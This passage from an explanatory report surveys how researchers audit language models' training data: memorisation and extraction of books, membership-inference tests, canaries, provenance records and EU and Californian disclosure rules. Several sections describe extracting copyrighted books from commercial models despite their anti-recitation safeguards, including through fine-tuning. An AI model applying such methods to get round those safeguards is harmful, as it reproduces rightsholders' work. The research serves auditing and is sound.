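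They first had to remove old material from the newer books, since *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model could have memorised from other sources. They then moved through each book in small steps, scoring every 50-token stretch given the 50 tokens before it. The highest score in the newer book became the threshold for the older one.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are this low because each covers a sequence of 50 tokens. A probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to a typical token probability of about 38%, which is how well the model could predict the most predictable stretch of unseen prose. A passage with a probability of one in a billion would almost never appear in the model's outputs, yet it is a trillion times more likely than the highest of these thresholds.

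By this measure, the model had memorised more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). Raising each threshold by a factor of 100,000 reduced the shares to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%, so most of the evidence did not depend on borderline passages. But the method doesn't give a false-positive rate, because the threshold is the maximum in one control book, and a different control might have produced a higher one. As a precaution, the researchers also applied the strictest threshold, 10⁻²¹, to all the books.

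Most of this memorised text would never reach a user. Someone who wanted a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that clear the threshold and also appear within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualified word for word, or 18.7% with small differences allowed.

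### Why a failed test proves little

The fourth book in the experiment, *Killer Instinct*, was also in Books3, but only one stretch of it cleared the threshold. An auditor who inferred from this that the book was absent from the training data would have been wrong.

The Wikipedia experiment shows the same thing on a larger scale. All 5,000 candidates were in OLMo 2's corpus, but only about 3% passed at the low false-positive rates that researchers prefer. The model may not have memorised the others, or it may have stored them in a form that this prompt does not bring out. The test limits how often an auditor wrongly claims memorisation, but not how often they miss it. To detect documents that the model was trained on but did not store word for word, an auditor needs membership inference, which looks for weaker traces.

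### Planting text in the corpus

It is hard to tell from a finished model why it memorised one passage and not another. It may have memorised a sentence because the sentence was simple or because it appeared hundreds of times in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Hubble* by training their own models on a corpus in which they had planted text.

The eight main Hubble models cover every combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion weights), corpus length (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and training data (with or without the planted text).

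The planted items stand in for material that causes trouble in real models. For copyright, the researchers used passages from Wikipedia articles about recent events and from popular and unpopular works in Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. They also took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and planted one at random from each pair, to test whether a model remembers the wording or only the content. For privacy, they used biographies built from a template, court cases and chat logs. They also planted questions and answers from several standard AI tests.

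The researchers randomly assigned each planted item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the items. Together, the repetitions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, too little to harm the models' general abilities.

This design solves the matching problem because only a random draw separates the items that never appeared from the rest. Each model with planted text also has a counterpart without it. The researchers can therefore approximate counterfactual memorisation for many passages at once, without a new training run for each.

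Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. When a password appeared only once, models trained on the smaller corpus memorised it better than those trained on the larger one, as one would expect if a fixed capacity has to cover more text. The researchers also trained six more 1-billion-weight models with the text planted at different stages, and found that a model can forget text it stops encountering. They recommend that developers enlarge the corpus to dilute sensitive material, and place such material early in training.

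Dilution reduces memorization only if the number of copies stays the same as the corpus grows. That is plausible for a password that leaked once, but a larger web crawl would probably pick up more quotations from a famous novel. The Hubble models are also small, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as in the larger Hubble corpus.

### Which books come out

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran the largest survey of individual books, testing 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3. They used 50-token prompts and 50-token endings, as did the later experiment with control books. They moved forward 10 characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping sequences for *The Great Gatsby*. They took such small steps because they did not know where the developers had divided the text during training, and a prompt that starts in the wrong place can miss a memorised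 passage.

The researchers counted an ending as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it. By this standard, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Using a deterministic procedure, which gives the same output every time, the researchers could get the model to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter novel from just its first few words.

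The 0.1% cut-off is very strict compared with the thresholds from the control books, so the survey probably understates how much the models have stored. It is a better guide to how much a user might see, but still a rough one, because the researchers later found that a single deterministic attempt can often recover a slightly altered version of a passage whose exact wording has a probability of only about 0.1%.

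The survey also shows why an average is of little use to an individual author. The same model can contain one novel almost in full and next to nothing of another, even though both may have been in its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that this complicates both sides' arguments in court. Developers can't truthfully say that their models contain only statistical patterns, and lawyers suing on behalf of all authors can't assume that a model has copied all their books.

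The survey covered only base models with public weights. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same with four commercial models, whose developers try to prevent them from reciting copyrighted text. The amount of text they extracted ranged from a small fraction of a book to nearly all of one, depending on the model. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper counts these results among the evidence that some commercial models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted material.

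A low extraction figure for a commercial model is hard to interpret because the model may have stored the passage and its safeguards may have blocked the output. The extraction also cost money, and the prompts included text from the book, so someone without a copy of the opening would have had more trouble getting started.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported that three leading models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned the models to expand plot summaries into full text. They then gave the models summaries of 81 books that were not among the examples and compared the outputs with the originals.

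Several findings suggest that the reproduced text came from the models' earlier training. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced passages by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, but machine-written stories had much less effect. The longest continuous passage reproduced in a single output was more than 460 words, whereas GPT-4o reproduced no more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning.

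Cooper, who also co-authored the conformal test and both book studies, published a detailed criticism in September 2026 after people involved in current or planned lawsuits asked about the paper. Cooper accepts that the long passages are real extraction and that fine-tuning can reveal text a model memorised earlier, but criticises the 85–90% figure.

That figure is the share of a book's words that fall within a match of at least five consecutive words. Liu and colleagues had the models generate 100 outputs for each excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and counted matches anywhere in the book. In Cooper's hypothetical example, the phrase "two cups on the table" appears once in 30,000 outputs and six times in the book, and all six places count as covered.

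A claim of extraction usually requires a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Cooper points out that in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, even though no single output contained more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was supposed to reproduce.

Cooper's other main objection is that a model could combine details from the summaries and match the author's wording by chance. Each summary was about half as long as the excerpt, followed the order of its sentences and named its characters. Liu and colleagues discounted matches that repeated five or more consecutive words of the prompt, but this doesn't exclude phrases that the model assembled from scattered words. If the summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk "down to the marsh", a competent model may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having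 seen the book.

According to Cooper, the study lacked a run of the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. It did include a control run with models fine-tuned on machine-written stories, which Liu and colleagues describe as showing minimal extraction. But in that run, GPT-4o's outputs covered 19.4% of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper argues that the same number can't count as almost no extraction in a control and as extraction of a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

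Liu and colleagues do not cite Cooper's note, but the appendix to their paper contains two checks that bear on the objections. One measures how much of each excerpt's wording and meaning its summary revealed. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, this was almost unrelated to the length of the longest match, with correlations between -0.09 and 0.09, so it is unlikely that the summaries produced the long passages. The check is much weaker evidence about the five-word matches, which a longest-match measure ignores.

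The other check estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers compared outputs written for one book with the text of an unrelated book. Average coverage was 11.1%, against 35.2% when they fine-tuned and tested on the same author and 48.5% when they tested on other authors. Chance therefore does not explain most of the coverage, though 11.1% is nearly a third of the same-author average. The comparison also leaves out any help from the summaries, because a summary of one novel does not contain the names and events of another. Measuring the combined effect of chance and summaries would require a newer book with its own summaries.

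On this evidence, the models have stored long passages from some of the books, and fine-tuning can make the models output them. It is unclear how much of each book they have stored, and the 85–90% figure is not a sound estimate. The figure also doesn't mean that a user could read most of a book this way, because the matching fragments are scattered among other text and putting them in order requires a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

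Even a genuine long match does not show where the model got the text. Popular books had higher coverage, which suggests that models learn some passages from quotations on the web. Liu and colleagues searched two large web corpora for the longest passages they had extracted. About 13% of the passages over 150 words were in neither corpus, even ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation, so the models may have learned them from complete copies of the books.

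### Whether the weights are a copy

If a model has memorised a book, the law may treat the model's weights as a copy of it. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that this follows from the technical facts under American copyright law. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and could in principle order the destruction of a model. However, a model contains a book's pages only as a certain chance of producing them, not as text that anyone can open and read. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a 2026 article by Mark Lemley and Cooper, discusses copies of this kind. The conformal test or a control book may show that a model has memorised two passages, but a passage that appears in one output out of three is very different from one that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

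Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. In a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this was reproduction under copyright law. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the English High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy because they did not store the images. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research and the English court on expert testimony, and warns against treating memorisation, a technical property, as equivalent to copying in law. Both rulings were first-instance and open to appeal.

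## Testing whether a document was in the training data

A developer may have trained a model on a novel even if nobody can get the model to recite it. Membership inference tries to detect from a model's behaviour whether a document was in its training data. Researchers call the documents in the training data members and the rest non-members. The idea comes from privacy research, so the literature calls the tests attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) found that models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon can reveal whether a particular record was in their training data. One of the datasets tested contained hospital discharge records, where membership alone discloses that someone was a patient.

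### From low loss to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers a model's loss on the documents in its corpus, so the simplest test calculates the loss on a document and classifies it as training data if the loss is below a threshold. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard software licence will have a low loss in almost any model, and an odd poem may have a high loss even in a model trained on it.

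In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the simple test on an image classifier, using 25,000 pictures it had trained on and 25,000 it had not. The test was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

Their alternative, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, allows for the difficulty of each item:

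1. Collect a pool of documents that includes the one in question, and train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of these models will have trained on the document.
2. Calculate each reference model's loss on the document.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it, and another to the losses of the models that did not.
4. Calculate the loss of the model under test, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

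The result is the likelihood ratio, where ℓ(x) is the loss of the model under test on document x:

Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ(x)) / p_out(ℓ(x))

Suppose the reference models that trained on a poem have an average loss of 2.8 and the others 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the model under test has a loss of 2.75, the ratio is about 20, meaning this loss is about 20 times as likely for a model that trained on the poem as for one that didn't. For the software licence, both groups might average 1.2 with the same standard deviation. The ratio is then 1, so a low loss is not evidence that the model trained on the licence.

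According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best test at very low false-positive rates among those that use only a model's outputs.

### Two ways to score a test

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of members the test identifies) against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

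A high AUC can hide a serious weakness. Suppose two tests rank the same number of documents from most to least suspicious:

| Rank | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | member | non-member |
| 2 | member | member |
| 3 | non-member | member |
| 4 | non-member | member |
| 5 | member | member |
| 6 | member | non-member |
| 7 | non-member | non-member |
| 8 | non-member | non-member |

Both tests put 12 of the 16 pairs of member and non-member in the right order, so both have an AUC of 0.75. An auditor who must avoid any false accusation can identify two of the four members with test A but none with test B, because test B ranks a non-member as the most suspicious document.

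Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. On their image classifier, the simple loss test identified no members at that rate. LiRA identified about ten times as many members as earlier methods at low false-positive rates.

### LiRA on language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because every reference model has to be trained from scratch. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them to find out how well LiRA works on language models. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and were trained on C4, a public collection of web pages.

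In the most realistic runs, each model saw each document once and trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for making good use of a computing budget. Each test used 128 reference models, and doubling that number barely helped.

| Weights (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

No model reached an AUC of 0.7. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, a test with that AUC would identify fewer than 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same result at every model size, and they suggest that small differences between training runs may explain some of the variation.

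For the 140-million-weight model, the researchers also looked at the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data. Of these, 713 were in it, but none of the 713 was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing its next 50 tokens. Membership inference can therefore detect traces that extraction misses, but its result for a single document is unreliable. For many documents, changing only the order of the training data could reverse the result.

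### Why a larger corpus weakens the test

LiRA works well when its two bell curves are far apart relative to their width. Morris and colleagues' argument about fixed capacity implies that the curves move closer together as the corpus grows.

By the earlier estimate, a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens can store about one bit per 520 tokens. If a 520-token document gets one bit, training on it doubles the probability of the whole text. The average loss falls by about 0.0013 per token, compared with a gap of 0.2 in the poem example. Chance differences between training runs could easily hide such a small change. The estimate is an average, however, and a document that appears hundreds of times in the corpus should be much easier to detect.

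The experiments support the argument only in part. When Hayes and colleagues kept the corpus at 8.3 million documents, larger models were easier to test, as the argument predicts. When they kept the model at 140 million weights and varied the corpus, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million documents and was below 0.7 for much larger collections. But it was also below 0.7 for very small ones, possibly because the model learns little from a single pass through so little text. Repetition had a clearer effect, with the AUC rising from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the same data.

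An 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens has nearly 1,900 training tokens per weight, compared with 20 in these experiments. A document that appeared only once in its training data is probably even harder to detect, but training 128 reference models at that scale to check this would take an impractical amount of compute.

### Tests that detected the date

Researchers have devised many tests that need no reference models and so take less compute. One of them, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens in a document, such as the lowest 20%. The idea is that a model will assign higher probabilities to rare words if it has trained on the text. Researchers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for several such tests, far higher than LiRA's in the realistic runs.

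Without access to the corpus, the researchers had to guess which documents were members, so they treated texts published well before a model's training ended as members and texts published afterwards as non-members. But an article from 2023 may mention events from 2023, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting whether the model trained on either. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies showing that the supposed members in these collections are easy to pick out even if no model has trained on them. When researchers removed such differences between the groups, the tests largely stopped working.

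*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that needs only the model's text outputs and a copy of the document. The auditor gives the model the first half of the document and samples 50 or 100 continuations. A program then calculates how much of the real second half each continuation covers with matching runs of words (n-grams). The highest coverage becomes the document's score.

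| Model tested | Members | Non-members | AUC of the coverage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 versions | Famous books | Books published after 2023 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | Wikipedia articles from before 2017 | Articles from after March 2024 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | Old versions of Wikipedia articles | New versions of the same articles | 0.57 |
| Pythia | Training documents from the Pile, a public corpus | Documents held out from the Pile | 0.53 to 0.54 |

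With GPT-4, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.57 when both groups covered the same subjects. Wording shared by the old and new versions may explain some of that fall. The Pile comparison avoids this problem because its members and non-members are separate samples from the same collection. The test did little better than guessing there, but that comparison used smaller models, which may have memorised less.

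Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with dates but conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o are more resistant to membership inference. This is hard to judge from their figures, because GPT-4o appears much easier to test than GPT-3.5 on the articles separated by date (0.83 against 0.65 to 0.68) but slightly harder on the paired versions (0.55 against 0.58 to 0.64).

Differences in style can also reverse a result. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on real conversations between patients and doctors. A standard membership test then rated conversations written by ChatGPT, which the model had not trained on, as more likely to be training data than the real ones. The researchers attribute this to the simpler language of the synthetic text.

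### The false-positive rate that outsiders cannot measure

Zhang and colleagues argue that better test data would not be enough for an author to prove in court that a developer trained a model on her novel. She would also have to show that the test rarely flags models trained without the novel. To measure how often it does, she would need to train such models herself, but she has neither the developer's corpus nor the money.

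Testing the same model on other books does not show how often the test would wrongly flag an author's novel. Suppose that, by chance, half of all models trained without the novel have a suspiciously low loss on it, while models always have a high loss on any other book they weren't trained on. If the author tries the test on 100 such books, she will get no false positives and conclude that the error rate is close to zero, even though it is 50% for her novel.

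She could avoid this trap by ranking her novel's loss among those of comparable texts, provided that the published text was a random choice from the whole group. The conformal test for memorised passages relies on a similar condition. Zhang and colleagues examine three ways to assemble such a group:

- Later books differ in date and style.
- Texts from just before and just after the end of training are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source months or years earlier, so the "before" texts may not be members either. OpenAI has also acknowledged that some of its training data may be newer than the official cut-off date.
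- Unpublished drafts of the same book cannot have been in the corpus, but the published version is usually more polished. Publication also changes what other people write.

To illustrate the last problem, they imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version of the book, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the novel.

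Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests that correctly identify a member of the training set often flag similar non-members too. An accused developer could discredit the evidence by showing these errors to the court.

The argument against treating membership inference as proof is convincing, but the method still has uses. Zhang and colleagues accept it for privacy checks by developers, who control the data and can train models with and without a given record. Even a test with an unknown error rate could help an author decide which books are worth a more expensive investigation. A developer could settle whether a document was used by proving what the training data was.

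### Planting marker texts before release

An outsider can obtain a sound false-positive rate by planning ahead. The method uses a random marker, or canary:

1. Before publishing an article, draw a code at random from a large set, such as all nine-digit numbers.
2. Put it where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't notice it, for example in hidden text on the page.
3. After the model's release, calculate its loss on the real code and on the alternatives, or on a random sample of them.
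4. Rank the codes from lowest loss to highest.

If the model did not train on the code, the code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, because nothing distinguishes it from the alternatives. If the auditor decides in advance to claim membership only when the real code is among the k lowest of N possible codes, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. With a billion possible codes and a cutoff at the lowest 10 million, the rate is at most 1%. This bound holds for any model and any corpus, so the auditor doesn't need to train anything.

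The code must be meaningless, or people might repeat it elsewhere, as they did with Harry Potter's name. The auditor also needs token probabilities to calculate the losses. The method doesn't work for books that are already published.

A developer may remove hidden text when cleaning the data, and a model may learn almost nothing from a code that appears only once, as happened with Tan and colleagues' planted numbers. A newspaper could repeat one code on every page, but a positive result would then show only that the developer had used something from its site, without identifying the article.

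Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which spread the random signal through the text. A secret random seed divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the program generating the text favours green ones. If a model trains on enough of this text, its outputs contain slightly more green tokens than expected by chance. Researchers have detected this when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. However, the owner must let a program choose some of the words, which few novelists would agree to.

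The other evidence they accept is the extraction of a long, distinctive passage.

### Pooling evidence over a whole document

In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (November 2026), Niu, Ge and Huang try to extract more evidence from ordinary documents. A model may have memorized only a few passages of a long document, so they divide it into chunks and calculate several measures for each one, including the loss and Min-K%. They combine these measures into one score, using a formula fitted to documents already known to be in or out of the training data. They then rank each chunk against chunks from documents known not to be in the training data to obtain a p-value.

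Niu and colleagues convert each chunk's p-value p to cot(πp) and average the results, so that weak results don't hide a strong one. If one chunk of eight has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest have 0.5, the average p-value is 0.44, which looks like chance. The converted values are about 318 for 0.001 and zero for 0.5, so the strong result still shows in their average of about 40. Finally, they rank the document's score against those of whole documents known to be non-members.

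They tested this on scientific papers from the Pile with a Pythia model of 6.9 billion weights:

| Method | AUC | Members identified at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone (as perplexity) | 0.534 | 4.2% |
| Combined measures, averaged over chunks | 0.760 | 7.4% |
| Combined measures, with the cotangent formula | 0.755 | 15.6% |

The AUC is higher than in Hayes and colleagues' realistic runs, perhaps because there was more text per document. Each paper supplied about 8,000 tokens, while documents in the LiRA experiments averaged about 400.

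The framework can also test a collection as a whole. When half of the papers were in the training data, it detected training data in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and practically all collections of 100. But it could identify fewer than 10% of the individual papers that were in the training data while keeping false positives below 10% of the papers it flagged.

Fine-tuning data was easier to detect. After a model had made two passes through a set of medical questions and answers, the method identified 53% of the records at a false-positive rate of 1%. This test also requires access to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

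Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies to this framework. Its guarantees depend on the known non-members being interchangeable with any tested documents that the developer did not use. Niu and colleagues calculate how much the error rates could rise if this is only roughly true, but an outsider cannot measure the discrepancy. In one medical test, changing the known non-members to include more long answers raised the share of false accusations above the 10% limit. Pooling could make the problem worse, because a slight difference in date or style across 100 articles can add up to a confident but mistaken result. The method also requires token probabilities and some documents of known status, which the developer may have to supply.

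### Fingerprints of a fine-tuning source

Huang and colleagues' method, from August 2026, needs only the model's text outputs and a sample of the data owner's material. It looks for a source's characteristic vocabulary and subject matter. The auditor begins with blank or neutral prompts, such as "however", to avoid steering the model towards the owner's material. A program turns the answers into new prompts and repeats this until it has about 2,000 outputs. It then scores their similarity to the owner's data from 0 to 1, and the auditor claims a match if the lower end of the confidence interval is above 0.5.

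The method worked even when the researchers tried to disguise the source by paraphrasing the data before fine-tuning, or by training one model on it and then training a second model to imitate the first. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the method detected 95.6% of the cases in which the developer had used the source and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the others.

That false-positive rate depends on the alternatives the researchers chose, and they set the thresholds using the same experiments. The alternative to the doctors' conversations was text written by ChatGPT, and the alternative to court cases from Delaware was cases from Arizona. The names of the two states were among the most distinctive words in the court cases. An innocent developer might have used conversations from a similar medical website, which would be much harder to tell apart from the doctors' conversations.

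The method also cannot identify a particular document. In some of the tests, the owner's sample contained none of the records used for fine-tuning, but the researchers still counted a match as correct because the sample and those records came from the same source.

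## Recording and proving what the data was

Membership tests use a model's behaviour to infer whether particular data was in its training set, which the developer could look up. Audits of proportions depend even more on the developer's records. In the earlier example of women in an occupation, the model would have looked perfectly faithful if the developer had reported the corpus figure as 20%, matching the outputs, instead of 30%. Outsiders can estimate parts of a closed model's data mix, for instance from its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), but an estimate is unlikely to settle a dispute over a few percentage points.

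### What a provenance record should contain

Provenance is the record of where the data came from and what the developer did to it. It should name the source and version of each collection. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, issues new versions regularly, so its name alone does not identify the pages. Auditors also need collection dates to find control texts that cannot have been in the training data, and rightsholders need to know which licence the developer used their work under.

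The record should also cover what happened to the data after collection, including which filters the developer applied. It should give the mixing weights (the share of training data that comes from each source), because these can differ greatly from the shares in the raw collection, as they did for Olmo 3. For synthetic text, the record should name the model that wrote it and the material that model worked from. Post-training data should be documented in the same way.

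### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the models' training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Subject | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
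| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones (over 3% of the public data of that type), and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled websites | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
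| User data | Whether the developer used any, and which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any, and which models generated it |
| Filtering | Measures against illegal content |

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

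For an audit of proportions, the biggest omission is the data mix, which the Commission says developers need not disclose. The middle size range covers a factor of 10,000, so a corpus of 2 billion tokens would fall in the same range as Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion. Two models' summaries could look the same even if one trained on 1% code and the other on 50%. Developers also need not describe how they select data to improve a model's abilities, although that selection can change who and what the corpus represents. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for replacing the precise figures in the group's proposal with broad ranges.

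The disclosure duties are especially light for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If the other model is on the European market, the developer has to name it and link to its summary if there is one, but doesn't have to disclose how much text that model generated or from what prompts. If the other model is not on that market, the developer has to describe its training data in general terms, but only if the data is known and either rightsholders need the information or omitting it would let the developer evade the other rules.

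If a company fine-tunes an existing model heavily enough to become legally responsible for the new model, it reports only the data it added. To learn about the rest of the training data, a reader has to follow the links from one model's summary to the next, and can go no further after reaching a model without a summary.

Developers do not have to list individual works. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that they tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular website. The AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether it used a specific work. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that rightsholders still have to prove in court that a developer used their content. A novelist who finds nothing about her book in a summary still has to test the model from outside.

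### Eighty summaries and 46 gaps

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searches for these summaries and grades them. By early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64, and 46 models that, by the lab's preliminary assessment, needed a summary and did not have one. The lab had found five summaries by 12 January and 39 by early August.

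The lab gives each summary two grades from A+ to F, using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, comprehensive and detailed enough. The usefulness grade measures whether people can act on the information, for example to enforce a copyright.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
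|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The best grades went mostly to small developers of open-data models. Their task is easier because they can link to the data and have little to conceal. But they have far less money than Google or OpenAI, so their summaries show that completing the form is no great burden.

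The lab described the weaknesses of the others in August, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form has a field for them. Most developers reported using Common Crawl but didn't give the version. Some wording was too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab could not tell whether Sol was similar enough to share Luna's summary, so some of the summaries it listed as missing may not be legally required.

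The lab can judge whether a closed developer's summary is clear and complete, but it has no corpus to compare the summary with, so a good grade does not mean that the summary is true.

### The case for disclosing less

Developers argue that their choice of data is a trade secret. Elon Musk's company xAI told a court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In a later filing, it added that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, and that California's training data law makes them share it without compensation (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). The Law Society of Ireland warns that disclosure also carries a legal risk, because European summaries could expose developers to lawsuits elsewhere.

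The trade-secret argument is strongest for mixing weights. Finding a good mix can take many trial runs, as it did for Olmo 3, and a competitor could copy a published recipe without doing those runs. The argument is weaker for the names of large public websites, which competitors can crawl too. Avoiding lawsuits is also a poor reason to withhold information from the people who may have been wronged.

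California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publicly describe their training data, including its sources, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). xAI sued to block the law in December 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues, because xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The court accepted that xAI had the right to sue but found its trade-secret claim too abstract (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit,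 where the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in favour of transparency on 22 July (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) attributes the European and Californian rules partly to academics who called for a kind of nutrition label for AI. A data summary is harder to check than a food label, which a laboratory can test against the food, because even an auditor who receives the whole declared dataset in confidence has to establish that the model was trained on it.

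### Tying a dataset to a model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. In their version, the verifier sees the data, the training code and the weights, and keeps them secret.

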